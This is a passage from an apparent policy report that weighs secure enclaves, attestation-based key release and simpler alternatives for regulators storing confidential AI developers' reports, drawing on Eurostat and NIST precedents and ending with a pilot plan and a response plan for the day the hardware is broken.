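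Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ran a larger test with Cybernetica in 2020 and 2021. *A proof-of-concept solution for the secure private processing* (Ricciato, Siil and colleagues, 2021) describes the test, which used synthetic location records for 100 million mobile subscribers over three months. An ordinary commercial server with SGX processed the records in a few hours, although the team had worried about the enclave's small memory. An AI regulator will have less text than that to compare.

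The design's rules for approving software are more relevant to AI reports than its speed. The enclave would run only code that all four "Enforcers" had signed: two departments of the mobile operator, the national statistical office and an external auditor. The statistical office could check that the code used the right method, and the operator could check that it revealed no business secrets. The auditor was to confirm that it suppressed small counts that might identify someone. For AI reports, the developers' trustee could take the operator's place.

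Eurostat closed the project in 2021 and published its reports. It later chose Cybernetica to build JOCONDE, a service that lets organisations in different countries compute joint statistics without exchanging their data. *JOCONDE MPCaaS* describes a design in which Eurostat operates the system and the participants sign a specification of each computation. The system uses secure multiparty computation, and each part of the computation runs inside a TEE. An attacker who broke one machine's TEE should therefore find only random-looking shares of the data. Eurostat's choice suggests that it didn't want to rely on enclaves alone. The AI Office could ask Eurostat for advice, since both are part of the European Commission.

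No AI regulator is known to process developers' reports in an enclave. This is only weak evidence that none does, because the search covered a few agencies' public pages and technical papers. Government tenders were not searched systematically, and the agencies were not asked. The closest known case is the Gemini test by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which involved a willing developer and no confidential reports.

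### Official guidance and expert ratings

An agency that wanted to try key release could start from *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft that NIST published in May 2026. It describes a prototype that analyses sample health data with an encrypted AI model. The prototype's key release works much like the Cal OES design, except that release requires two checks. A key broker compares the attestation result with one release policy, and a separate key-management system applies a second policy before it releases the key.

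That double check would suit Cal OES. The agency could write one policy and the developers' trustee could write the other, so neither could release a key alone.

The draft is a demonstration, though, not a standard that an agency could simply adopt. The prototype runs on Intel TDX in Microsoft's cloud, Knoll works for Intel, and Intel supplies both the verifier and the key broker. To make set-up easier, the sample files contain unencrypted passwords, which Bartock and colleagues warn against in real systems, and the software skips a certificate check. The draft also limits its assurances to patched platforms "under normal operation", which excludes a server with a DDRop device on its memory bus.

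*Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, by the American research institute RAND, is less helpful because it lists products by AMD, Intel, Arm and others without rating their maturity. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The attacks on memory modules disprove this.

Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, has published two sets of ratings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), published in April, rated attestation of work on AI chips "requires R&D" for governance-grade use, meaning that it was plausible but lacked a working prototype. The paper rated on-site inspection "currently deployable". Its demanding standard suits treaties, where a hostile state may own the chips and have years to take them apart. The attestation rating is a good reason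 not to rely on attestation from a developer's own machines, but it matters less for an archive on ordinary processors in a cage that the regulator helps to guard.

In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered their customers. None let customers of its model service verify that an answer came from a particular model in an enclave, although Amazon and Google sold enclaves separately. Ansari expected such verification to take two or three years and attributed the delay to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology. Amazon, Google and OpenAI had all provided tools for evaluating models, but none signed the results cryptographically. A regulator therefore can't treat attested test results as an existing feature that a developer only has to switch on.

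These findings are limited because the September survey left out Microsoft, which sells the attested service that Bicakci describes, and because the ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms in the September paper and agreed with the researcher on five.

Gloria Z is more hopeful, because companies already have a commercial reason to solve many of the problems that regulators face. For example, phones that check an enclave before sending a message do much the same job as an auditor. But she thinks the biggest remaining problem is that hardware is difficult to inspect. A regulator running a pilot can't solve that, and can only choose a use in which a hidden flaw would do limited damage.

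### Other ways to protect documents

Where officials have to read the reports themselves, a regulator has three alternatives to an enclave.

Developers could **encrypt each report to named officials' keys**. As in the archive design, each report has its own file key, but the developer's software encrypts a copy of that key for each official who may read the report. The officials keep their private keys on hardware tokens and open the reports on laptops that never connect to the internet. If five developers file quarterly and six officials may read everything, the regulator stores 20 reports and 120 small encrypted keys a year. Ordinary software can do this today, and the portal's administrators can't read the reports.

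Once an official has opened a report, no release rule limits what happens to it. Staff changes also create work, because somebody has to re-encrypt the old keys for each new official. The cheapest alternative to an analysis enclave is an offline computer in a locked room, which could compare several companies' reports. But the developers would have to trust the regulator's account of what the computer does.

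A **classified network** has no connection to the internet, and only people with security clearances can use it, usually in guarded rooms. It protects well against remote intruders and suits the classified testing planned under Executive Order 14409. It suits California less well, because the federal government controls clearances and Cal OES could not set up such a network alone. Many AI researchers are not US citizens and would struggle to get a clearance, so a developer might be unable to discuss its own report with the people who wrote it. People with clearances can also leak information, as Edward Snowden did with NSA documents in 2013.

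A reading room at the developer's site would work like the on-site review that American banks obtained after the OCC breach. Cal OES is about two hours' drive from San Francisco, where several developers have offices, but the AI Office's staff would have to fly in from Brussels. Officials will also want to take notes, which need as much protection as the report.

| Method | Main remaining leak | Can developers check what happens to a report? | Comparing several companies |
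|---|---|---|---|
| Named officials' keys | The officials and their laptops | No | On an offline computer |
| Classified network | Cleared insiders | No | Yes |
| Reading room | Officials' notes and memories | Mostly, since the report stays with them | Very difficult |
| Enclave | Whatever the release rule permits; attacks on the hardware | Yes, through attestation | Yes |

Encryption to named officials' keys is the sensible place to start for a regulator that receives 20 reports a year and mostly reads them. An enclave would need an audit, and one as long as Google's 100 person-days would take five person-days per report in the first year. A small program would need a shorter audit, but the regulator would have to repeat part of it after every major update. An enclave is worth that effort if programs, rather than officials, do most of the work on the reports, or if developers won't share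 their data without proof of how the regulator will use it.

### What a limited pilot would need

A pilot should test one job that the alternatives do badly. The enclave could take summaries in a fixed format from a few willing developers and answer a short list of approved questions about the combined summaries. Developers would still send their full reports through the normal channel, so nobody would depend on the pilot to meet a legal deadline.

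The team could begin with synthetic summaries, as Eurostat did, and then move on to old summaries about retired models and weaknesses that developers have already fixed, because a leak of those would do little harm. It should use current reports last, if at all.

**Staff.** At a rough estimate, the regulator needs two engineers to build and run the software, an analyst to judge whether the answers are useful, a security officer without administrator rights, and a part-time lawyer. The developers' trustee and the outside auditor should each provide an engineer who can rebuild the program and read attestation reports. The lawyer should start first, because Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, not computing, were the main bottleneck in double-blind tests.

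**Code review.** The regulator, the trustee and the auditor each read the source code, build it and sign the measurement if their results match. They then need to do what Trail of Bits calls negative testing, which checks how the system handles misbehaving components and malicious inputs. The four WhatsApp flaws are good cases to test first. In each case, either the enclave should not start or the developer's software should not send anything. The team should repeat the tests after every update.

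Splitting the archive key among three custodians is easier than writing the key-custody agreement between them. The agreement must settle how quickly they respond when the key service restarts, what they do if a court orders them to hand over a share, and who takes over if one of them closes down. It should also require all three to erase their shares when the pilot ends.

Response times matter more than they may seem to. Suppose each custodian has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least two of the three is

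3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

so about one restart in 36 would have to wait. If each custodian names a deputy and the chance rises to 99%, fewer than one restart in 3,000 would wait.

Eurostat's rule that every Enforcer must sign an update lets any one of them block it. That is acceptable in a pilot, because the regulator can stop the enclave until they agree. A system that received urgent incident reports would need the faster route described earlier, in which the auditor can stand in for the trustee. The pilot is a good time to rehearse that route with a harmless update. One named engineer should read the chipmaker's security notices every week and, when necessary, raise the minimum firmware version that the verifiers accept.

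**A plan for the day the hardware is broken.** Given how many attacks researchers published in 2025 and 2026, the team should expect this to happen during the pilot. It should agree in advance that any published attack counts if it works on the pilot's processors and lets someone read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation reports, whatever the official severity score. The plan could run as follows:

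1. A custodian suspends key release within the hour.
2. Developers send anything new encrypted to named officials' keys, which both sides have already exchanged and tested. This encryption should be post-quantum, in case the emergency is a broken signature algorithm.
3. The security officer uses the log of key releases to list every summary that the analysis enclave could have decrypted since the flaw first existed.
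4. The regulator warns the affected developers within 72 hours, the deadline that US bank regulators accepted in July 2026.
5. The regulator, the trustee and the auditor decide whether a patch, a different processor or better physical security solves the problem. If they restart the enclave, they do so with new keys.

Step 3 works only if the key service was safe. If the flaw also affected the machine running the key service, or let an attacker forge the attestation reports the service relies on, the log may not show everything that leaked. In that case, the regulator should warn every developer in the pilot.
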